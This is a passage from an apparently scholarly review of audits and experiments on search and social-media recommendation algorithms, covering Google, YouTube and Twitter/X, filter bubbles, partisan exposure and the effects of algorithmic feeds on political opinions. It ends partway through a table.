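An audit could measure the effects of personalization and wording separately. Suppose Ana and Ben write their own queries about abortion. The effect of personalization is the difference between Ana's page and a clean browser's page for the same query, minus the noise floor. The effect of wording is the difference between the clean browser's pages for Ana's query and for Ben's. Only personalization fits Pariser's idea of a filter bubble, since the effect of wording would occur even if Google knew nothing about either of them. Habib and colleagues use the term more broadly,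 calling the overall result a "filter bubble effect".

*Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) cites work by Trielli and Diakopoulos on partisan searches in the United States, which found that Google tends to return similar results even when the queries reflect different ideologies. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared the audiences that reached news sites through Google Search with those that arrived in other ways. On a scale of political alignment from 0 to 10, the variance within a site's audience averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits, so the audience from Google was more politically mixed on average. Each reader could still have seen mostly one side, because the variance describes a site's audience, not the range of sites that one person reads.

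### Many wordings sent by artificial users

*Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian project that first used fixed queries and later varied ones. In 2021 and 2022, nearly 1,000 volunteers installed a plug-in that regularly ran preset searches on Google Search, Google News, Google Video and YouTube. It collected about 4.85 million sets of results over ten months. The design followed that of Krafft and colleagues in Germany.

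In October 2021, two volunteers' lists of Google results for "Scott Morrison", then Australia's prime minister, had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same links in the same order. Similarity fell on 15 October, when reports of a press conference entered the results, and again for several days from 23 October, when Google showed fewer ordinary links. Results differed between volunteers mainly because of location. For example, a search for "vaccine" brought up nearby vaccination centres.

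The preset searches ended up in the volunteers' own search histories, so the team felt it could not send queries about Covid-19 conspiracy theories or opposition to vaccines, and used general terms instead. Wording and history may matter most on those subjects, so the 0.91 applies to the kind of search least likely to divide people.

The second phase, which began in 2024, removes this restriction by using artificial users. People and AI tools write many queries on one subject, ranging from "are vaccines harmful?" to "how often should I get vaccinated?". Virtual machines, each with a browsing history that represents a different persona, then submit these queries repeatedly. The researchers can therefore vary wording and history separately, and look for the point at which two phrasings stop returning similar pages. They expect "Scott Morrison achievements" and "Scott Morrison legacy" to return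 similar pages, and "Scott Morrison controversies" to return different ones.

Bruns and colleagues already consider the idea that search engines put users into individual filter bubbles "thoroughly disproven", and their first phase supports this view for identical general queries. Their second phase will test harder queries, with a mix of phrasings that depends on how well the people and the AI tools imitate the wording of real partisans. Donated searches could supply that wording. *Opting in but not Donating?* describes an attempt to link donated Google searches to a survey about the 2025 German election, and examines separately who agreed to donate and who completed the donation.

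### Who watches extremist channels on YouTube

Records of what real people watched on YouTube show that extremist videos have a small audience, a few of whom watch very heavily. Chen and colleagues took their channel categories from lists by earlier researchers and watchdog groups. Their "alternative" channels, such as those of Joe Rogan and Steven Crowder, present discredited views as marginalised ones. Their "extremist" channels include that of David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan. The categories are broad, and Rogan's channel alone accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on alternative videos.

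During the study, 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% at least one extremist video, compared with 44% for mainstream media. Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% (about seven of the 1,181 people in the sample) accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. Recruiting or missing a few such viewers would change the totals a great deal, so the low installation rate among resentful people matters.

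People who already subscribed to a video's channel accounted for 61% of views of alternative videos and 55% of views of extremist ones. Including people who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type raises the shares to 93% and 85%. Among people who had watched any extremist video, subscribers spent an average of 15 minutes a week on such videos, and non-subscribers about two seconds.

Recommendations followed the same pattern less closely. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for only 49% of the cases in which someone followed a recommendation to an extremist video. The rest came from people who subscribed to none, though some of them may have subscribed to alternative channels. Such cases were few, but YouTube's suggestions made up a larger share of occasional viewing than of regular viewing.

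Hostile sexism, or resentment of women, also predicted what participants watched. In the study's model, people with the lowest scores in 2018 watched alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week in 2020, and people with the highest watched for 383 minutes. This suggests that demand came before the viewing in the study, but it doesn't show where the demand came from. Some of these people may have found their channels through recommendations before YouTube's 2019 change, and their subscriptions don't show whether they did.

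### How viewers reached the videos

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) had a much larger sample but less information about each viewer. It used Nielsen's desktop browsing records for 309,813 people who visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019. The records list the videos people opened but not the ones YouTube recommended. The team labelled 974 political channels, including a group it called "anti-woke", made up mostly of critics of progressive movements.

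The researchers looked at the page each person opened just before a video. The table gives the percentage of views that came through each main route. The final column adds the first two, the homepage and the list beside a video, because both consist largely of recommendations.

| Type of channel | From another video | From the YouTube homepage | From an outside link | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
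| Left | 40.1 | 10.7 | 33.7 | 50.8 |
| Centre | 32.0 | 9.4 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Anti-woke | 38.6 | 12.0 | 35.5 | 50.6 |
| Right | 37.7 | 7.2 | 40.2 | 44.9 |
| Far right | 35.8 | 7.9 | 41.3 | 43.7 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that nearly 55% of far-right views began somewhere other than a recommendation, but they count the homepage as one of those other routes. Counting it as a recommendation raises the share of far-right views that could have come from recommendations from 36% to 44%. That is still less than for left-leaning or anti-woke channels, so recommendations did not play an unusually large part in far-right viewing.

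Links from outside YouTube accounted for only a slightly larger share of extremist views than of other views, a smaller difference than the studies' summaries might suggest. In the Nielsen data, they brought in 41% of far-right views and 40% of centrist ones. Chen and colleagues found that about 47% of extremist views and 52% of alternative views came from outside YouTube, compared with 41% to 42% for other videos. The sites people came from differed more. Social networks with loose moderation, such as Gab and 4chan, preceded 9.3% of extremist views, a large share for sites with so few users. In the Nielsen panel, about half of the people who went straight from a news site to a right-wing or far-right video came from a right-wing or far-right site.

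Both teams had to use the order of page visits to infer how people reached a video. If someone read an article in one tab and then started a recommended video in another, the visit to the video would count as coming from outside the site.

In the Nielsen data, more than 70% of people who watched political channels in a given month got at least 80% of that viewing from one of the six political categories. Some of this uniformity probably reflects light viewing. A person needed to watch only a minute of political video in a month to be included, and anyone who watched a single political video would score 100% for one category. About 80% of visits to YouTube consisted of one video, so there were probably many people like this.

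Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for rabbit holes, meaning viewing that becomes more extreme, in sessions of at least 20 videos. If recommendations had been leading people to more extreme videos, far-right videos should have been more common toward the end of a session. They were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start, and were no more common in longer sessions than in shorter ones.

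A test within sessions would miss a change that takes months. Over the four years, the far-right audience shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016, but far-right channels' share of all time spent on YouTube rose from 0.17% to 0.30% because the remaining viewers watched more. The panel can't show whether this increase came from their own choices or the homepage's recommendations, because it has no record of what the homepage offered them.

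## Algorithmic and chronological timelines compared on Twitter and X

Twitter users could switch between an algorithmic timeline, later named "For You", and a chronological one, later named "Following", so an auditor could save both from the same account at the same moment. Because the user, the follow list and the day's news are the same for both, a difference between the feeds shows what the algorithm changes, given whom a person follows. On YouTube, by contrast, an auditor has to estimate what a viewer would have watched without the recommender, and Google has no unranked list of pages to compare with its ranked one.

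### What the baseline contains and what it lacks

Twitter also influences whom people follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranked feed has shown them, so over time the algorithm also changes the chronological timeline it is compared with. Twitter's "Who to Follow" box suggests accounts directly.

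Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested Twitter's account suggestions with 20 puppet accounts, starting on 21 September 2022. Each puppet began by following a candidate in one of five close US Senate races. Twice a day, half of the puppets followed accounts that Twitter suggested, and the other half followed accounts retweeted by those they already followed. The researchers also sampled real followers of the same candidates. The table gives the share of followed accounts that leaned toward the candidate's side.

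| First account followed | Twitter's suggestions | Contacts' retweets | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican candidate | 20% | 79% | 43% |
| Democratic candidate | 41% | 51% | 47% |

Twitter's suggestions produced the least one-sided lists, even though the suggested accounts followed one another more densely than the retweeted ones did. This may be partly because the lists contained less politics, since the researchers' "neutral" category includes accounts that post about other things. Each puppet also started from a single account, and two that began with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning accounts than right-leaning ones. Still, the result counts against the idea that Twitter's suggestions sorted new users into partisan lists.

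The algorithmic timeline includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. These have no chronological counterpart, since a list of all strangers' posts would cover nearly all of Twitter. Such posts made up 55% of the algorithmic timelines collected in 2020 for *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021). Differences between the two timelines therefore come both from reordering posts by followed accounts and from adding posts by strangers.

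Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used a different baseline for posts from strangers (accounts a user doesn't follow): the timelines of politically balanced puppets. They created 120 puppets on X, 30 in each of four groups. Left-leaning puppets followed ten left-leaning media outlets and four Democratic accounts, including Kamala Harris's, and right-leaning puppets followed the equivalent outlets and Republican accounts. Balanced puppets followed outlets from both sides and both presidential candidates, and neutral puppets followed nobody. From 2 October to 19 November 2024, the team collected 9.79 million posts from the "For You" timelines and compared the strangers that partisan and balanced puppets saw. This comparison shows how the follow list affects the algorithm's choice of strangers, but not how a feed with strangers differs from one without them.

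### How many sources, and how concentrated

Bandy and Diakopoulos grouped about 9,000 followers of members of the US Congress into eight communities, four on the left and four on the right, and picked a typical member of each. They then set up eight sock-puppet accounts, each of which followed nearly all the accounts that one of these users followed and did nothing else. Twice a day from 10 April to 11 May 2020, a program saved the first 50 posts in each puppet's algorithmic timeline and the first 50 in its chronological one.

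| Average over the eight puppets | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct accounts seen | 663 | 1,169 |
| Share of posts from the ten most frequent accounts | 52% | 24% |
| Gini coefficient across accounts | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Share of posts with a link to another site | 51% | 18% |
| Share of links that led to the ten most frequent sites | 64% | 56% |
| Share of posts on the ten most common topics | 84% | 89% |

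A chronological timeline gives the most space to whoever posts most often. The paper's introduction puts the share of the ten most frequent accounts at 45% in the chronological timeline and 21% in the algorithmic one, and the paper's other figures also show a fall of about half. For one puppet, CNN supplied 10% of the chronological timeline and 3% of the algorithmic one. The Gini coefficient was lower in the algorithmic timeline for all eight puppets. The algorithmic timeline had a wider variety of accounts, but its topics were slightly more concentrated.

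The algorithmic timeline still showed fewer links in late 2022. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, saved both timelines of 18 of the puppets from the "Who to Follow" audit twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022, around the US midterm elections. Their counts imply that 21% of the chronological posts contained links, compared with under 4% of the algorithmic ones. An auditor who measures slant only by the news sites that posts link to would miss nearly all of the algorithmic feed.

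Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing algorithmic bias on twitter*, found that Twitter's algorithm made exposure more unequal among a user's friends, meaning the accounts the user follows. This need not contradict Bandy and Diakopoulos, because exposure can become more unequal among friends while becoming more equal across the whole feed. Suppose Ana follows four accounts, and her chronological timeline has 10, 4, 3 and 3 posts from them, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.28. Her algorithmic timeline has 4, 1, 1 and 0 posts from them and one post from each of 14 strangers. The Gini coefficient falls to 0.14 across every account that appears, but rises to 0.5 across the four accounts Ana follows. The strangers make her feed more varied, even though the algorithm favours some of her friends over others.

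The two audits also differ in design. Bartley explains on a project page for *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* that half of the puppets got the personalized timeline and the other half got the chronological one. Because the two feeds came from different accounts, differences between puppets could have added to the effect.

From 11 to 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension saved each person's algorithmic timeline while an overlay hid it from them, and a request to Twitter's API fetched the chronological one. The participants then answered questions about the first ten posts from each timeline, shown in mixed order. On average, the two sets of ten had only 2.35 posts in common, a Jaccard index of about 0.13.

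Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the data from Milli and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is not a replication. Milli and colleagues examined posts, while Efstratiou and colleagues examined how many participants each account reached. Because 77% of the sample leaned left, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Their centralization score is 0 when every account reaches the same number of people and approaches 1 when a single account dominates. It was 0.24 in the chronological timelines and 0.46 in the algorithmic ones.

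Most of the rise probably came from Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter on 28 October 2022. His posts reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological timeline and 179 in the algorithmic one, while the next most widely seen account, the US president's, reached 74 and 68. Milli and colleagues cite a report by the newsletter Platformer, published three days into their data collection, that Twitter had built a special system to show people Musk's posts first. Musk denied this, but if the report was right, the February figure may reflect a temporary boost.

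The number of distinct accounts fell from 22,900 to 11,800 in the same comparison, but the saved algorithmic feeds contained fewer posts, so the drop is not evidence of less variety. The rise in centralization also does not contradict Bandy and Diakopoulos, who counted accounts within individual feeds. A feed can include more accounts than before even if half of all users see the same account.

### Posts from the other side

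A feed with more sources does not necessarily contain more opposing views. Bandy and Diakopoulos classified accounts as "bipartisan" or specific to the left or right. Bipartisan accounts made up 31% of the chronological timeline, 18% of the algorithmic one, and 9% among posts from accounts the puppets did not follow. The drop between the two timelines was larger for left-leaning puppets (43% to 22%) than for right-leaning ones (20% to 14%), and the bipartisan share rose slightly for one far-right puppet.

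The definition of a bipartisan account makes a fall likely, though. Apart from well-known accounts popular in communities on both sides, an account counted as bipartisan only if at least one puppet on each side saw it. Any other account was given the label of the side that saw it, so BroadwayWorld, a theatre news site, was labelled "Niche Left". When an algorithm fills eight feeds with hundreds of accounts that the puppets don't follow, many will reach only one puppet and count as partisan whatever they post. The result is good evidence that the two sides' feeds had fewer accounts in common, but weaker evidence that they contained less cross-cutting content.

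In contrast, Efstratiou and colleagues found in 2023 that chronological timelines, which contain what people chose to follow, were more politically sorted than algorithmic ones. They linked participants who had seen the same account, then measured how far linked participants shared the same politics, with 0 meaning no sorting by party. The measure was 0.15 for the chronological timelines and 0.06 for the algorithmic ones.

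An average like this can hide opposite effects on the two parties. The researchers also compared the politics of the accounts people followed with the politics of those in their algorithmic timelines. The table gives their counts as shares, excluding neutral accounts.

| Participants | Left-leaning accounts: followed | Left-leaning accounts: shown | Right-leaning accounts: followed | Right-leaning accounts: shown |
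|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 39% | 7% | 14% |
| Independents | 30% | 24% | 22% | 29% |
| Republicans | 6% | 5% | 50% | 57% |

Compared with the chronological timeline, the algorithm shifted the feeds of all three groups to the right. Democrats saw twice as much from right-leaning accounts, which made their feeds more cross-cutting. Republicans already followed few left-leaning accounts and saw even less from them, so their feeds became more congenial.

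Milli and colleagues found that the algorithmic timeline was more partisan than the chronological one by 0.24 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies by the same amount. Posts in the algorithmic timeline also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, and said they valued its political posts less than those in the chronological timeline. The partisanship score does not measure which side a post favours. Because non-political posts count as zero, the score can rise either because a feed has more political posts or because those posts are more extreme.

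Ranking posts by what people say they want would not have solved this. The team reranked each participant's roughly 20 posts by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new list was less partisan and less angry, almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility toward the participant's own side. The pool was small and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it, so it may have contained few civil posts from opponents. The test still shows how a feed that people like more could also be narrower.

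Ye and colleagues came closest to finding a filter bubble. They measured how often each stranger's posts appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top, and calculated

amplification = (E_partisan + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1

For left-leaning puppets, E_partisan is a stranger's average exposure among those puppets, and E_balanced is the stranger's average exposure among balanced puppets. If E_partisan is 5 and E_balanced is 3, the amplification is 6/4 − 1, or 50%. Left-leaning puppets saw more of left-leaning commentators, with the largest amplification above 50%, and less of Musk and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The pattern was reversed for right-leaning puppets.

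These puppets clicked on nothing, so following a dozen or so accounts was enough to tilt X's choice of other accounts to show them. But "less opposing content" here means less than balanced puppets got. A left-leaning puppet's chronological timeline would have come from left-leaning outlets and Democrats, so the accounts X added may have brought in some opposing views. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Efstratiou and colleagues, whose baseline was each person's own follow list. It also covers accounts of all kinds. For news sources alone, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, found less ideologically congenial material in the algorithmic timelines of 243 people.

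### A lean to the right

A feed's political lean is separate from its variety or its balance for a given user, because a feed can lean right for everyone while including many sources. In the midterm audit, Duskin and colleagues scored the accounts that posted from −1 (left) to +1 (right), based on whose posts those accounts retweeted. The algorithmic timeline raised the average score by 0.12. The difference between puppets with right-leaning and left-leaning follow lists was 1.54, about 13 times as large.

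The shift of 0.12 was small but consistent, and its effect depended on the puppet's political leaning. The chronological timelines of left-leaning puppets were further left than the average account they followed, perhaps because the most partisan accounts posted most, and the algorithm brought the feeds back toward that average. It also cut election posts from 31% to 25% of these puppets' feeds, which may have contributed to the change because non-political authors pull the average toward zero. For neutral and right-leaning puppets, the algorithm moved the feed away from the centre.

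Ye and colleagues' neutral puppets followed nobody, so their timelines show what X offered new users during the 2024 campaign. Among the 20 accounts they saw most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. The puppets chose interests at random when they signed up, so those choices are unlikely to have caused the lean. But the study did not measure how much each side posted or how popular its posts were, so the lean may partly reflect the supply of posts. The same problem applies to the right-leaning homepages that centrist puppets received on YouTube.

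To find out why right-leaning accounts gained reach, Efstratiou and colleagues used each account's politics, verification, posting style and contact with Musk to predict how many more participants it reached in the algorithmic timeline. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained the most, and accounts that stirred up conflict also gained. News organisations and posts with links lost reach. With these factors held constant, leaning right made no difference. The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited more from their behaviour and Musk's attention than from their politics.

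Musk's interactions with accounts explain only part of the lean, since left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones in the same model. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, against 48 expected by chance, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, against 55. Controlling for these interactions tests whether the code favours conservatives as such, but a Democrat whose feed contains twice as many right-leaning accounts as the follow list would predict still has a feed that leans further right, whatever the cause. The data are also observational, so Musk may have replied to accounts that were already rising.

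### The takeover and the published code

Only the audits by Bandy and Diakopoulos and by Bartley and colleagues predate Musk's purchase of Twitter. The audit of "Who to Follow" covers periods before and after it. Duskin and colleagues say their midterm data come from just before major changes at Twitter, but they saved the first feeds five days after the purchase. The other results date from February 2023 and late 2024, when Musk owned the platform.

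No team ran the same audit before and after the takeover, so these studies don't establish that variety gave way to a rightward lean. The 2020 puppets followed different accounts from the 2022 puppets, and the 2023 data came from people. The lean may also predate the takeover. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Twitter researchers, published in 2022 and covering about two million users, in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. The reach of commentators, influencers and Musk seems to be newer.

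Twitter published part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, a month after Milli and colleagues finished collecting feeds. According to Ye and colleagues, the system finds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by tracing who follows whom and who engages with whose posts. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then scores each post by how likely the user is to engage with it, and further rules filter the list. Milli and colleagues count ten kinds of predicted engagement in the April 2023 version, including retweeting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes. The code also contained labels for Democratic and Republican authors and for posts by Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think these were probably for testing and monitoring, not for ranking.

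The release left out the trained models and key parameters, so outsiders could not run it to see what a given user would be shown. It also describes the system as it was in spring 2023. Ye and colleagues estimated that accounts users don't follow supplied about half of the "For You" timeline by the time they wrote, up from 37% in 2023. Bandy and Diakopoulos measured 55% in 2020, but they used sock-puppet accounts that never clicked, so the long-term trend is unclear. X can change the ranking without notice, and the most recent of these audits ended in November 2024.

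The paired comparison is now harder to repeat. Milli and colleagues fetched the chronological timeline through Twitter's API, and Duskin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that changes to the API had made their study of "Who to Follow" impossible to replicate. Auditors may be able to avoid the API by reading both timelines from the web page, as the puppets in the midterm audit did. They would need to check the time stamps in the "Following" timeline, because it works as a baseline only if the newest posts come first.

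## Randomised experiments that change what people are shown

Saving a Twitter user's algorithmic and chronological timelines at the same moment shows how the algorithm changes the feed, but not how several weeks of that feed affect the user, who may follow new accounts, spend longer on the platform or change an opinion. Comparing people who already use the algorithmic feed with people who chose the chronological one would not isolate these effects, because the two groups differ in other ways. In 2023, X users on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use the platform for hard news, and any of these traits could explain a difference in their politics.

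Random assignment removes this difficulty because the groups given different feeds are alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody measured. Researchers can then look for exposure effects (changes in what people see) and attitude effects (changes in what they think). Only exposure effects are direct evidence about narrowing, but attitude effects are relevant to Pariser's larger fear that narrow results harm democracy.

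Platforms constantly run randomised experiments on their own users but seldom publish them, and they have given only a few outside academics access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes what other researchers do instead. Some build imitation platforms, which they control fully but which nobody uses in daily life. Others write browser extensions that change what people see on the real site.

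### One week of each timeline

In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang and colleagues used a browser extension to control which X timeline people saw. They recruited Americans through the survey site Prolific in November and December 2023. In the first week, the extension only recorded posts. In the second, it restricted each person to either "For You" or "Following", chosen at random, and in the third it switched them to the other timeline. Of the 822 people who joined, 243 completed enough of the study to be included in the analysis.

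Posts with links to news sites made up 3.26% of what people loaded in their chronological week and 0.94% in their algorithmic week. People loaded about 700 more posts in the algorithmic week, but about 30 fewer with news links.

To measure how congenial the news was, the team used scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates outlets from −42 (most liberal) to +42 (most conservative). They multiplied each score by the reader's own ideology, from −3 to +3:

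congruence = reader's ideology × outlet's slant

*The New York Times* scores −8.13, so a link to it counts as 24.4 for an extremely liberal reader and −8.1 for a slightly conservative one. Average congruence was 2.8 points lower in the algorithmic week, and outlets were 1.2 points closer to the centre. The team had expected the algorithm to show people more congenial and more extreme outlets. According to the abstract, the algorithm's news was also slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

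These results cover very few posts. Someone who loaded 2,000 posts in the algorithmic week would have seen about 19 news links, and a political argument with no link to a rated outlet did not count. Neither score measures variety, since ten links to the same centrist newspaper would get mild scores on both.

Participants noticed when the news in their own feed leaned further one way, but the timeline they were shown did not change their trust in that news or their opinion of whether X favours one side. The surveys asked almost nothing about policy except a question about regulating social media companies, so the study cannot show whether a feed changes political opinions.

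### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the feed's effect on political opinions. Between July and September 2023 they paid American X users, recruited through the polling company YouGov, to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. The study contains two experiments because participants had been using different feeds beforehand. One measures the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of turning it off for the 3,759 (76%) who had been using the algorithmic feed.

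Some participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The table gives the share of each kind of post.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

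The algorithm raised the conservative share by more than the liberal share, so the algorithmic feed leaned right relative to these users' chronological feeds. The users still saw nearly twice as much liberal content as conservative content.

The next table shows, in percentage points, how turning the algorithm on or off changed people's answers and behaviour. Every effect in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is.

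| Outcome | Turning it on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican issue priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holds an anti-Zelensky view | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

The first outcome, an average score for how far people prioritised Republican issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose from 37.8% to 42.5% of the maximum. Individual scores seem to move in steps of a third, so the increase is about the same as if one person in seven had added one of these issues to their priorities. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 8.7 points. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

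Turning the algorithm on had no significant effect on party loyalty or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too settled to change in a few weeks, while views on current events are less fixed.

Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the policy and news questions, but turning it off did not reverse the shift. That change moved people by 0.02, and the reported p-value implies a range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a reversal of the same size. The group that had the algorithm turned off was three times the size of the group that had it turned on, so a small sample does not explain the result.

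The researchers trace this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Those who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. As Milli and colleagues had pointed out, such follows also change the chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had never switched. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may already follow the accounts it favours, and turning it off doesn't undo those follows. This might also explain why moving users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes in an experiment run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

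The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Only 556 people in the turning-on experiment let the team see whom they followed, and the 3.7-point rise in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. The team randomised feeds, not follows, so the data cannot show how much of the change in opinion came from following new accounts. Opinions may also persist on their own once formed. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, though it could not account for personality.

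### Milder news and a more conservative feed

The two studies agree on the quantity of news but seem to conflict on politics, since one found that X's algorithm made the news more moderate and the other found that it pushed conservative content. This is partly because they looked at different posts. Wang and colleagues scored only links to rated news outlets, while Gauthier and colleagues used language-processing software to classify the posts themselves, including those by activists. An algorithm that replaces newspapers' posts with activists' posts could make the few remaining news links milder while making the feed as a whole more political.

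They also measured slant against different reference points. As in Efstratiou and colleagues' data, a shift to the right makes a Democrat's feed less congenial, so both results can describe the same change. In Gauthier's data, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of what Republicans and independents saw. Wang's data show a similar pattern in the first week, before anyone's feed had changed. Left-leaning users got 2.7% of their news links from right-leaning outlets in the algorithmic timeline and 1.5% in the chronological one. Right-leaning users got 11.8% of theirs from left-leaning outlets in the algorithmic timeline and 13.5% in the chronological one. In Wang's sample, 62.5% of users leaned Democratic, so some of the moderation that Wang and colleagues found may be a small rightward shift in a mostly liberal group.

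Time may also matter. A week gives participants little time to follow new accounts, and in Wang's design those new follows could blur the comparison. Half the participants had the algorithmic week first, so accounts they followed then could appear in their chronological week. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possible carry-over. The studies also ran a few months apart in 2023, and X's ranking may have changed in between.

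### Changing the balance of recommendations on YouTube

YouTube has no chronological setting that researchers can randomise. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, linked by recommendations collected from YouTube. They fixed the recommendations and let people choose what to click, whereas Brown and colleagues had fixed people's clicks to see what YouTube would recommend.

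Each person watched a first video and then chose the next from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. Three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video just watched in the "slanted" version, and two did in the "balanced" version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from either side at random. The team asked participants about the issue a week before they watched the videos and again immediately after.

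People shown slanted recommendations watched a higher share of videos from their own side than people shown balanced ones, by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 points among conservatives. Whichever recommendations they saw, people also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had clicked at random.

Effects on opinion were small or absent. Among conservatives and moderates, the only effects found came from one minimum-wage experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, but some of the null results do not rule out a change of that size. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the results are consistent with an effect as large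 as 0.04, which the team equates with 16% of people moving one step on every question.

The slanted version based its suggestions on the latest video, so anyone who crossed to the other side then got suggestions mostly from that side. A person clicking at random would pick their starting side 75% of the time at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version, a difference of about half a video over four choices. Conservatives' viewing changed by about that much, and liberals' by about half as much. The null result on opinions therefore applies to a modest change in viewing during a session that averaged 23 minutes.

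The first video had a clearer effect. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the two groups ended with similar opinions. In a fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Whether the videos became more extreme made no detectable difference, but moderates again moved slightly toward the side they watched.

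The University of Pennsylvania's summary describes the effects on viewing behaviour as limited too, which understates them. Slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose. They also lengthened sessions by 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video and shortened them by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative one. The direction of both changes fits a sample that leaned liberal.

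Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 people. For the first three experiments, they analysed only 6,044 of 7,851 recruits, after removing repeat participants and people who did not engage. The recommendations did not reflect participants' watch histories. The team presents its results as evidence against the claim that YouTube radicalises people on a mass scale, but leaves open what years of viewing might do and whether a small group is unusually susceptible.

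### Steering YouTube toward balanced news

In another experiment, *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the watch history that fed the recommender on people's own YouTube accounts. They first tested the idea on 8,600 sock puppets that replayed the histories of 215 real users. Playing extra news videos raised the share of news in a puppet's recommendations, and playing more of them tended to raise it further.

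The team then ran a four-week experiment between November 2022 and January 2023 with 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week. In the second and third weeks, an extension on some people's computers played a news video every ten minutes in a background tab. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist ones and one from a right-leaning one. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, and a control group saw nothing new. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough YouTube.

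In the background-video group, news rose from 7.9% of recommendations in the first week to 16.4% during the treatment, while it stayed near 8% in the control group. News also rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of what people watched. In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 19% of recommendations but had dropped to 8.7% of what people watched. Most people's final week fell around Christmas or New Year, which may explain some of the drop. The banner had no measurable effect, and only 12.7% of those who saw it clicked through to the news.

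Recommendations also became less one-sided, especially for conservatives. The table shows the average slant of political and news videos before the treatment and in the final week, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

| Participants | Recommended, before | Recommended, after | Watched, before | Watched, after |
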